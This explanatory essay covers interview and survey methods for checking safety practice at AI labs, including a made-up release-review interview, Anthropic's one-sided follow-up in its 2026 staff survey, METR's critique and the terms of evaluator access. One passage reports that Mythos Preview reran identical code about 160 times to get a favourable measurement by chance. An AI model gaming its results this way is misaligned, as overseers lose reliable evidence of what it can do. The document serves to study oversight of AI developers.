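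The homeowners in the trial had little reason to hide what they wanted from a window, and nobody checked whether their accounts of past purchases were true. The trial shows that probing makes people say more about a harmless subject, but not whether an engineer would admit that a test was cut short.

Deng and colleagues used the interview with each person in the two randomly assigned groups to build an AI imitation of that person, then tested how well it predicted the person's reactions to advertisements. Imitations built from the probing interviews also did no better than those built from fixed questions.

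*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found the same for moral dilemmas. An AI interviewed 46 adults about their lives, and another AI used the transcripts to predict their choices in 25 dilemmas. Twenty-six of the adults answered both tailored follow-ups and four fixed ones, such as a request for a rule and a time they broke it. Predictions were right about 40% of the time with the tailored follow-ups and 39% with the fixed ones, and guessing the most popular answer did equally well.

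For 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues audited, the transcript contained no evidence of the person's actual choice, though the same transcripts did help the AI guess people's personality types. An interviewer could likewise learn that an evaluator is cautious without learning whether they objected to the June launch, so it is better to ask about the launch.

Interviewers can also ask too many follow-up questions. Shortly before starting a 2026 study of views on migration, also called *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke and colleagues tried a newer model as the interviewer. It went off topic and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to the older model. A lab employee who has agreed to talk for 40 minutes may have time for careful questions about one launch, but not three.

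### An invented interview about a release review

In this invented interview, an outside researcher talks to an engineer who ran cybersecurity tests on a model that a hypothetical lab launched in June 2026.

The researcher first asks how a model gets from testing to release. "Nothing goes out until the evaluators have finished and the review group has signed off," the engineer says. This is the company's policy almost word for word, so the researcher asks about the last launch the engineer worked on. "That was the June model. It went out on Thursday the 18th."

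The researcher asks what the engineer was doing the week before. "I was running the long cybersecurity test. It normally takes ten days, and this time we gave it four." The researcher doesn't comment on this and asks what happened when the four days were up. "I posted the results in the team channel and said the long test was partial. The head of the review group gave it a thumbs-up."

The researcher asks how the engineer learned that the model could launch, instead of recording this as the approval. The engineer answers, "The product manager told me that afternoon. I assumed the two of them had talked."

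The researcher then asks how the June launch compared with the previous one. "In March we had a meeting. But a couple of the short tests finished late that time too, and nothing came of it." Finally, the researcher asks how four days had seemed at the time. "Normal, to be honest. The last six days of that test had never turned up anything new."

| Subject of the answer | What is new | Is it first-hand? | Record that could confirm it |
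|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | Nothing | Yes, as the engineer's understanding of the rule | The written policy |
| The launch | The date | Yes | The release announcement |
| The long test | Four days instead of ten | Yes, the engineer ran it | Test logs from June and earlier launches |
| The thumbs-up | An informal response to partial results | Yes for the response, no for what the reviewer meant by it | The message and its time stamp |
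| Permission to launch | It reached the engineer through the product manager | Yes for the conversation, no for any approval behind it | A sign-off form, if there is one |
| The March launch | A meeting, and late tests without consequences | Yes, if the engineer attended the meeting and saw the test results | The meeting invitation and the March logs |
| Why it seemed normal | A belief that the last six days add nothing | Yes, as the engineer's view now | Old logs for the belief, messages from June for whether the engineer held it then |

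The engineer's first answer was sincere, but after six follow-up questions it looks incomplete. The interview doesn't establish that the lab broke its policy, because that depends on whether a four-day run counts as finished and whether the head of the review group can sign off with a thumbs-up. The next step is to ask that person what the thumbs-up meant.

The engineer also never said why the test had only four days. A researcher who had asked, "So they cut it short to make the launch date?" might well have got a yes, and would then have reported commercial pressure as the reason. Asking "How did it come to be four days?" would have left room for other explanations, such as a late build or a server failure.

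### What probing can't reach

Follow-up questions can only recover what someone noticed and still remembers. The hypothetical engineer wasn't present for any conversation between the product manager and the head of the review group. Asking the engineer more about it would produce guesses, and a person who wants to be helpful may not label them as such. The researcher needs to talk to someone who was there.

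Probing also works badly when people have decided not to say something. A reluctant engineer can stay vague if the question is neutral, and may end the interview if it is insistent. In the survey by Barari and colleagues, the first round of elaboration probes raised the dropout rate by two or three percentage points, even though the question was only about the country's most important problem.

The most useful follow-up questions for lab staff are often also the riskiest to answer. If an engineer describes a test, a researcher could check its date, length and approval against records, but these details are confidential and could identify the engineer. Before asking for them, an interviewer should explain how they will use them and remind the engineer that refusing is allowed. The interviewer should record any refusal, but a refusal doesn't show that the answer would have been bad for the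 company.

Follow-up questions can't recover some skills, even when the person is willing to share everything. Someone who memorised all 70 of the nurses' cues still wouldn't recognise a sick infant as quickly as the nurses did. To find out how good an evaluator's judgement is, an outsider would have to watch them work or test them.

Asking for reasons carries a different risk, because people can nearly always think of one. The engineer may have believed in June that the last six days of the test were useless, or may have thought of that explanation only when the researcher asked. Repeating the question won't show which happened, and may make the engineer more attached to the answer. Asking whether they said so to anyone before the launch is more useful. If they did, there may be a message, or a colleague who remembers the conversation.

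## Selective follow-up in Anthropic's 2026 staff survey

Selective follow-up means asking further questions only of people who answered one way, and the best-documented case at an AI developer comes from Anthropic. In early 2026 the company asked 16 of its staff what a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do. Although this was a written survey rather than an interview study, Anthropic sent follow-up messages to five people, which served the same purpose as an interviewer's follow-up questions. The outside evaluator METR later examined how Anthropic had used these messages.

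### Sixteen answers about an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's safety policy at the time set capability thresholds that called for extra safeguards. A model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher working remotely. The company had used automated tests to show that its models fell short of this, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the tests that they could no longer show this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore relied mainly on the staff survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

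Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then messaged the other five. It reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

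The company contacted these people because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with saying the model could replace a researcher, such as doubting that it could manage a week-long task even with human help. Someone who gives both answers has probably misunderstood something, and asking them is better than guessing what they meant.

But the other eleven could have misunderstood too. The 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. Anthropic treated a very low estimate as a reason to question a "likely" answer. A very high estimate would be an equally good reason to question an "unlikely" answer, but the published results don't show which answer the person who estimated 700% gave.

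Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included respondents from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. The company acknowledged a drawback, which is that people with less experience of a model may not be able to judge it well.

The system card gives the original split and mentions the follow-up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, summarizes the survey more briefly: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The summary leaves out that five people had first answered differently, although the report refers readers to the system card. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

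The survey mattered less for the release than this may suggest. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply a security standard that it already applied to the model, and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose to prepare a report on those risks anyway because it wasn't sure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, were responsible for the final decision.

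### METR's review

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR objected that only people whose answers implied higher risk had to explain their answers. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it hadn't seen the messages themselves.

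METR classed the selective follow-up as a minor issue, which on its scale means very unlikely to change the Risk Report's main conclusion. The follow-up still changed the survey's results, reducing the number of people who thought replacement was likely or already possible from five to zero.

One of those five never directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic told METR this and said the person "was clearly answering something different" the first time. That may be true, but it shows only that the first answer was unreliable. METR considered the published "none" inaccurate and proposed saying that one participant hadn't directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the original version of the review, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

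METR removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out that word, and METR also expected Anthropic to restore it. The omission matters because, according to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. They could believe that and still answer "unlikely" to a question about modest changes without contradicting themselves.

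METR was more worried about the answer options than about the follow-up. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who estimated a 45% chance had to choose the same answer as someone who estimated almost no chance. If all 16 people had estimated 40%, the survey would still have reported zero out of 16, even though a 40% chance of crossing a safety threshold is cause for concern.

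The wording also favoured a particular result. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level, and the introduction called the survey "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and introduction might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, and that the table might lead them to understate the model's abilities. As with the sexual-harassment survey described earlier, respondents could tell what the researchers were looking for.

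METR's broader objection to Anthropic's argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level staff would not have covered this possibility.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, in the months since the release, that Opus 4.6 had automated much of any risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, so it deserves credit for the appearance of such a critical document with no redactions.

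### How questioning one side changes the count

An invented example shows why it matters who gets a follow-up question. Suppose 16 employees take a similar survey. Four think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. One of the four therefore says no and three of the 12 say yes, so the survey records six yeses and ten noes.

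Now suppose that a follow-up conversation always clears up a misreading.

| Who gets a follow-up question | Final number of yeses |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| Only the six who said yes | 3 |
| Only the six who said yes, and one gives way to pressure | 2 |
| Only the ten who said no | 7 |
| Everyone | 4 |

When the company questions only the six who said yes, the three who had misread the question change their answers to no. The person who wrongly said no isn't asked again, so the count is three yeses instead of the correct four. If one of those three also senses that a yes is unwelcome and backs down, the count falls to two. A critic of the company who questioned only the ten who said no would finish with seven. The same 16 people can thus produce a count of two, three or seven without anyone asking an unfair question, except perhaps of the person who backed down.

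More generally, if $T$ of $N$ people truly think the model meets the threshold and a share $e$ of each group misreads the question, the number who first say yes is

$$T(1-e) + (N-T)e.$$

Questioning everyone gives $T$, but questioning only these people removes the second term and leaves $T(1-e)$, which is too low unless $T$ or $e$ is zero.

Selective follow-up can still be better than none. In the example, the raw count is two too high and the selectively corrected count is one too low. Under these assumptions, selective correction comes closer to the truth whenever fewer than a third of the people truly think the model meets the threshold. The drawback is that its errors are always undercounts, which are convenient for a company that wants to release a model.

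Misreading alone could easily have hidden one person who truly thought the model met the threshold, but probably not several. If all five first answers were mistakes, as Anthropic believed, then five of the 16 people (about 31%) misread the question or changed their minds. If such a person was just as likely to answer wrongly, there would be a 31% chance that they were among the eleven whom nobody questioned. For two such people, the chance that both were among the eleven would be about 10%.

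That calculation assumes that nobody changed their answer because of social pressure in the follow-up, and that possibility is harder to rule out. "More pessimistic views upon reflection" could describe someone who thought carefully and changed their mind, or someone who noticed which answer their colleague wanted and gave it. The respondents themselves might not know which they did.

### METR's trial with software developers

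METR also doubted that staff can judge how much AI affects their work, because of a randomised trial it had published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

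These developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped with work they had done themselves, often only days or weeks earlier. Anthropic asked its staff to predict what a model might do after three months of future improvements, which is harder. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who hadn't spent much time with the model.

The developers in the trial overestimated how useful AI was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was further from replacing a researcher than they thought. The trial is a reason to treat the staff's answers as imprecise, but it doesn't show that the survey understated the risk.

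The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that more recent models do seem to speed developers up considerably. METR also found that its trial method had become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks. It thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its data suggested. This is the non-response problem again, and random assignment can't solve it because the developers excluded themselves or their tasks before METR assigned anything.

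Company records avoid errors of memory but can still mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that lines of code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August of that year the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

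### How Anthropic judged later models

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, "as they did in the last model release", but didn't hold one this time.

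The earlier fall is weak evidence for that. When a company questions only the people who said yes, the number of yeses can fall but can't rise. Questioning all 18 might have raised it.

The two surveys are also hard to compare. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave one of the higher answers about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend. Perhaps the two groups had different standards, or the answers don't closely track a model's abilities. The headline results alone show a rise from zero to five.

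Anthropic considered the new results consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. The blogger Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that this was the wrong question. The objection seems right, because 5 of 18 is also consistent with the model being able to replace one. To rule out a dangerous ability, a company needs evidence that would have looked different if the model had it.

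By then Anthropic had redefined the threshold. A model now crossed it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The decision now rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement rather than the survey. The officer formed this judgement by talking to employees and watching how research was going, and Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it.

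After the change, the decision no longer relied mainly on a flawed survey, but it was also harder to check. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had written down the questions and counted the answers. When one officer talks informally with colleagues, outsiders cannot tell whether the officer asked the optimists and the pessimists the same questions. Anthropic did publish examples of the model's failures, including about 160 experiments in which Mythos Preview mostly reran identical code, trying to get a favourable measurement by chance. These examples show that the model had weaknesses, but Anthropic selected them for that purpose.

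Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it didn't exceed Mythos Preview's abilities. The case for Opus 4.8 therefore depended partly on the earlier judgement about Mythos Preview.

thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. A graded score shows change more clearly than a count of yes answers. But the newer Mythos model scored lower than the older one, so a difference of a few points probably means little.

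### Rules for even-handed follow-up

The simplest rule is to ask everyone the same follow-up questions, which takes an afternoon with 16 people. If researchers want to question only those whose answers seem inconsistent, they should define "inconsistent" before reading any answers, and the definition should cover inconsistencies in both directions. In Anthropic's survey, this would have meant following up on a very low productivity estimate combined with "likely" as well as a very high estimate combined with "unlikely".

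In a larger survey, researchers can question a random sample of each side. Suppose 160 people answer in the same proportions as in the invented example, with 60 yeses and 100 noes. The researchers question all 60 yeses and find that 30 had misread the question. They also question 20 of the noes at random and find that two should have been yeses. Since they questioned a fifth of the noes, they estimate that there are ten such people in total. The corrected number of yeses is 30 + 10 = 40, which is the true number. The chance that a random sample of 20 noes would include none of the ten is just under 10%.

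Following up with everyone doesn't prevent pressure to change answers. If one of the four people who truly think the model meets the threshold changes their answer under pressure, even a follow-up with all 16 will count only three. It helps if the person asking has no stake in the release and doesn't know the first answers. They could begin with "What did you take 'replace a researcher' to mean?", then show everyone the same definition and ask for a fresh estimate. A question like "Did you really mean likely?" would reveal which answer caused concern.

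METR recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "below 1%". It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each person had used the model. Percentages would make the follow-up more informative too, because Anthropic's options couldn't show whether someone's answer had moved from 60% to 45% or to 2%.

Researchers should publish the first answers beside the final ones, which for Anthropic's whole result would have taken only a small table. They should count a refusal or an unclear reply at follow-up as missing, whichever way the person first answered.

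| First answer | Staff | Not asked again | Below 50% after follow-up | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 11 | – | – |
| Likely within three months, or already possible | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Selective follow-up is easier to commit and harder to notice in semi-structured interviews, because the interviewer chooses most follow-up questions on the spot. An interviewer who expects reviews to be rushed may ask three more questions when an engineer says the June review went smoothly, and none when another says it was a mess. To guard against this, researchers can ask every interviewee the same two or three follow-up questions about the most important claim, whatever the first answer was. Afterwards they can use the transcripts to count how many follow-up questions each kind of answer received.

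## Checking interviews against other evidence

Asking everyone the same follow-up questions gives a fairer picture of what staff believe, but they could all be wrong about whether the June model had its review. To find out, a researcher has to compare their answers with logs, messages and other witnesses' accounts, though some kinds of corroboration are much stronger than others.

### How far one answer should move a belief

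Suppose a researcher thinks, before interviewing anyone, that there is a 70% chance the review took place. An engineer then says it did. If the review took place, perhaps 95% of staff would say so. But perhaps 60% would say so even if it hadn't, because they were repeating the policy, misremembering or protecting the company. (All the numbers here are invented.)

Dividing 95% by 60% gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the answer favours one possibility over the other. Bayes' theorem tells the researcher to multiply the odds by it:

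$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 3.7$$

Odds of 3.7 to 1 equal a probability of 79%. The engineer's yes raises the probability by only nine percentage points, since most staff would have said yes anyway.

Suppose the engineer also says that a reviewer sent the hacking test back on the Tuesday because someone had switched off one of the model's tools, and a log shows that the test ran again that afternoon. The chance of hearing such a detail and finding a log entry that fits it might be 50% if the review took place and 5% if it didn't.

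| What the researcher hears | Chance if the review took place | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare yes | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 79% |
| A detail that matches a log | 50% | 5% | 10 | 96% |
| A bare no | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 23% |

Nobody knows the true percentages for staff at an AI lab, so it is worth trying several. If the chance of a matching detail without a review were 20% instead of 5%, the researcher's confidence that the review happened should fall from 96% to 85%. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes the researcher ask how likely the same answer would be if the review had never happened, which is easy to forget after a friendly and convincing interview.

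The choice of which detail to check matters. For example, an engineer might say in an interview that a reviewer asked for a test to be rerun. A log may confirm that the test ran again, but evaluators rerun tests for many reasons, and the engineer may be wrong about who asked. A message from the reviewer asking for the rerun would be much better evidence. The match between the interview and the log is weak evidence if the engineer looked at the log before the interview, or if the interviewer mentioned the rerun first.

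Records can also be wrong. A manager may fill in a sign-off form a week after the launch and backdate it. An automatic time stamp is harder to get wrong by accident, though it shows only when someone opened or sent a file, not whether they read it.

### Admissions and shared sources

In the table, a bare "no" changes the researcher's view much more than a bare "yes", because few people would deny a review that took place. Lawyers call a damaging statement about oneself a statement against interest. American courts sometimes accept second-hand reports of such statements, reasoning that people rarely make them unless they believe them.

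What an interviewee stands to gain isn't always obvious. An evaluator who says there was no proper review may be criticising the product managers and arguing for a bigger evaluation team. If 20% of unhappy evaluators would deny that there was a proper review even when there was one, and 60% would deny it when there wasn't, the researcher's confidence that one took place should fall from 70% to 44%, not to 23%. A lab employee who admits that the company's new model is frighteningly capable is also promoting it, whereas an engineer who says "I was supposed to check the results and I didn't" has much less to gain.

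Several interviewees' answers count as separate evidence only if each person learned the information independently. Three independent yeses, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, would take the researcher from 70% to 90%. If all three engineers heard about the review from the same product manager, their answers amount to one report, and the researcher should stay near 79%, the figure after a single yes.

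A document can also share a source with an interview. An engineer's account may match the system card perfectly because both come from the same internal summary. The match would then show only that the engineer had read the summary.

### Turning transcripts into data

Researchers have to decide what a statement means before they can weigh it. "It was basically a formality" could mean that the reviewers were careless or that the model was obviously safe. In a study with many interviews, researchers usually define a set of labels, called codes, and mark the passages that fit each one.

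A second coder who labels the same passages without seeing the first coder's choices can reveal vague definitions. The percentage of passages on which the two agree is a misleading measure, because they would agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders look through 100 passages for signs of a rushed review. Each applies the label to ten passages, but they choose only five of the same ones. They agree on 90 of the 100 passages, which sounds good. By chance they would agree on 82, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.44. The coders agree easily about the many passages that have nothing to do with rushing and poorly about the few that might.

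A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right, since two people trained by the same supervisor can share a misreading. Some qualitative researchers, including Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, reject coder agreement as a standard because they see coding as interpretation, which two thoughtful people may do differently. Their position is reasonable for a study of what reviews mean to staff. But if the question is whether an engineer said a test ended early, two careful readers should agree, and the study should report how often they did.

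AI models can now label hundreds of transcripts in minutes, and Field and colleagues used one to sort their interviewees' positions. But even an accurate model can miscount rare events. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages describe a shortened review. A model that identifies 90% of them and mislabels 5% of the others will label about 95% of all passages correctly, but it will count about 93 shortened reviews, more than half of them wrongly.

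Running the same model twice tests its consistency but won't catch errors it makes both times. Having people label a random sample, including passages the model rejected, is better, as is publishing both the passages it wrongly accepted and those it wrongly rejected. Removing company names first also makes sense. Nobody seems to have tested, on interviews like these, whether a lab's own model classifies criticism of that lab more leniently than criticism of a rival.

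### How nuclear inspectors combine evidence

Nuclear plants have assessed their safety culture for decades. *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (IAEA, 2016) describes five sources of evidence: documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. The assessment team analyses the results from each method separately before combining them, so one dramatic interview is less likely to affect how the team interprets the other evidence.

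The team then looks for themes that recur across the methods and for places where their findings conflict. It describes the culture as it is before comparing it with the IAEA's account of a strong safety culture. At an AI lab, written policy might allow any evaluator to stop a launch, and most staff might agree on a questionnaire that this is so. If an observer then sees junior evaluators wait for their manager to speak at every meeting, the team can go back and interview those evaluators about the conflict.

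The evidence that such assessments predict safety is mixed. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) compared safety-culture survey results from almost every American nuclear plant with measures of plant performance. Plants with better scores tended to perform better at the time, and there was some sign of a link with performance a year later. But the study tested only a questionnaire, not the full combination of methods, and staff may give better scores because their plant is running well.

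A case from the oil industry is more worrying. In November 2004, gas blew out beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform. In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, Stian Antonsen (2009) compared a survey of the platform's safety culture from before the accident with the investigations that followed. The survey was favourable, but the investigators, who interviewed staff and read documents, found serious weaknesses, including poor compliance with procedures. Hindsight could explain some of the contrast, because people who know about a blowout will look for its causes and find them, but the survey still gave no useful warning.

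### The Dutch central bank

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began supervising behaviour and culture at financial firms after the 2008 crisis and hired psychologists to help. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) explains how the bank studies matters such as how a board makes decisions and whether anyone challenges a dominant chief executive. Supervisors read minutes and board papers, have people fill in questionnaires, interview board members and other staff, and sit in on board meetings. They then discuss their findings with the board.

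Supervisors can judge interviews with directors much more easily if they have first sat in on a board meeting. If every director says that the board welcomes dissent but nobody disagreed at the meeting, the supervisors can ask about that. Directors will behave better than usual with a supervisor in the room, so open debate at the meeting is weaker evidence of how the board normally behaves than a lack of debate would be.

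The central bank's own examples suggest that some boards recognised themselves in the findings and changed, but this isn't evidence that the method works in general. No published study seems to have checked whether the firms the bank judged worst later had more trouble than the others. The comparison would be hard to make because a supervisor who finds a problem also tries to fix it.

The Dutch central bank also has legal powers that outside evaluators of AI companies lack. A bank can't easily refuse to show its supervisor the board minutes, while these evaluators have so far depended mostly on the company's consent.

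### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for audits of frontier AI developers, based on how much confidence an audit can support. All four levels include interviews, but at higher levels auditors can interview more people and compare their answers with more evidence.

| Level | Whom auditors interview | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Key staff, about company structure and who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice |
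| 2, moderate | Safety, security, policy and product staff, about practice compared with policy | Problems outside the areas sampled, and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | All relevant staff, over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Staff at short notice | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of |

An audit would have to reach the second level to answer the question about the June launch. At that level, auditors would compare what staff say with release checklists, records of decisions and logs of concerns raised with superiors. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit could conclude, for example, that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. They roughly estimate that a second-level audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit.

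Below that level, interviews do little to test practice. If auditors ask only senior staff how the company is organised, and largely take the company's statements at face value, the answers will have likelihood ratios close to that of the engineer's bare yes.

Short notice matters because it leaves staff less time to prepare. Suppose a company with something to hide gets three weeks' warning, circulates the logs and agrees on an account. The chance that an engineer gives a matching detail without a real review might rise from 5% to 25%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 10 to 2, and the same answer would raise the researcher's confidence that the review was real from 70% to only 82%, instead of 96%. Most companies wouldn't do this, but the fourth level is meant for cases where the auditor can't rule it out.

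Companies can also refuse to share evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may. The strength of the inference should depend on how often companies with nothing to hide also refuse. For example, if 40% of companies that did a proper review would refuse to share the logs, and 80% of those that didn't would refuse, a refusal should lower a researcher's confidence that the company did a proper review from 70% to 54%. If all companies refuse by habit, a refusal should barely change the researcher's confidence.

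The four levels are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether audits at one level catch more problems than audits at the level below. In January the paper described the second level as achievable by about mid-2026 and the fourth as currently infeasible. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably conduct some of these audits. These staff know the work better than most people do, and they have an interest in more of it being done.

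### What evaluators could see and publish in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR doesn't list staff interviews in its summary of this access, so the evaluators depended heavily on what each company chose to tell them.

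The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave the exercise without an announcement until it approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell how many companies, if any, dropped out, whereas they know that 157 people didn't take part in the interviews by Field and colleagues.

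The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also said that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

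Some reviews had stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during its checks before publication. However, a reviewer who reads only a company's report can check its reasoning but can't confirm that the events it describes took place.

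On 15 October Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR "employee-like access" and explaining that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, says that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

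Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues on the risk team. This allows conversations without a company minder and removes much of the legal worry about confidentiality that an engineer would have with an ordinary researcher. But it isn't a promise that managers will never learn who said what, which an engineer with a complaint about their own manager would probably want before talking.

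The first large assessment involving this access appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran between 12 August and 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and compared their answers with internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. METR could now question staff directly, whereas when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey that spring, it had only the questions and Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations.

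The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

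Access to private documents had already proved useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the best estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but then said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. An engineer speaking to an outside interviewer that month would probably have repeated the public wording, and the interviewer would have had no way to learn of the uncertainty behind it.

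METR didn't simply adopt the company's view either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering them some of the resources its researchers use, including discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

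Apollo's terms are the most relevant to interviews. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

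This rule forces the evaluators to corroborate what they hear, which is good practice, but it also makes the least documented events the hardest to publish. If an engineer told Apollo that a reviewer had approved a model in the corridor without reading the results, there would be no log of it. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation before publishing the claim, and the request could reveal which engineer had talked. The interview may therefore stop being private as soon as Apollo wants to use it. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, one of which involved an employee who had dealt with METR, engineers may well think about this before answering.

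Readers should also give much more weight to an attestation from OpenAI when it embarrasses the company, because it is then an admission against interest. They learn little more from one that makes OpenAI look good than they would from a press release.

| Arrangement | Company's control over publication | Conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|
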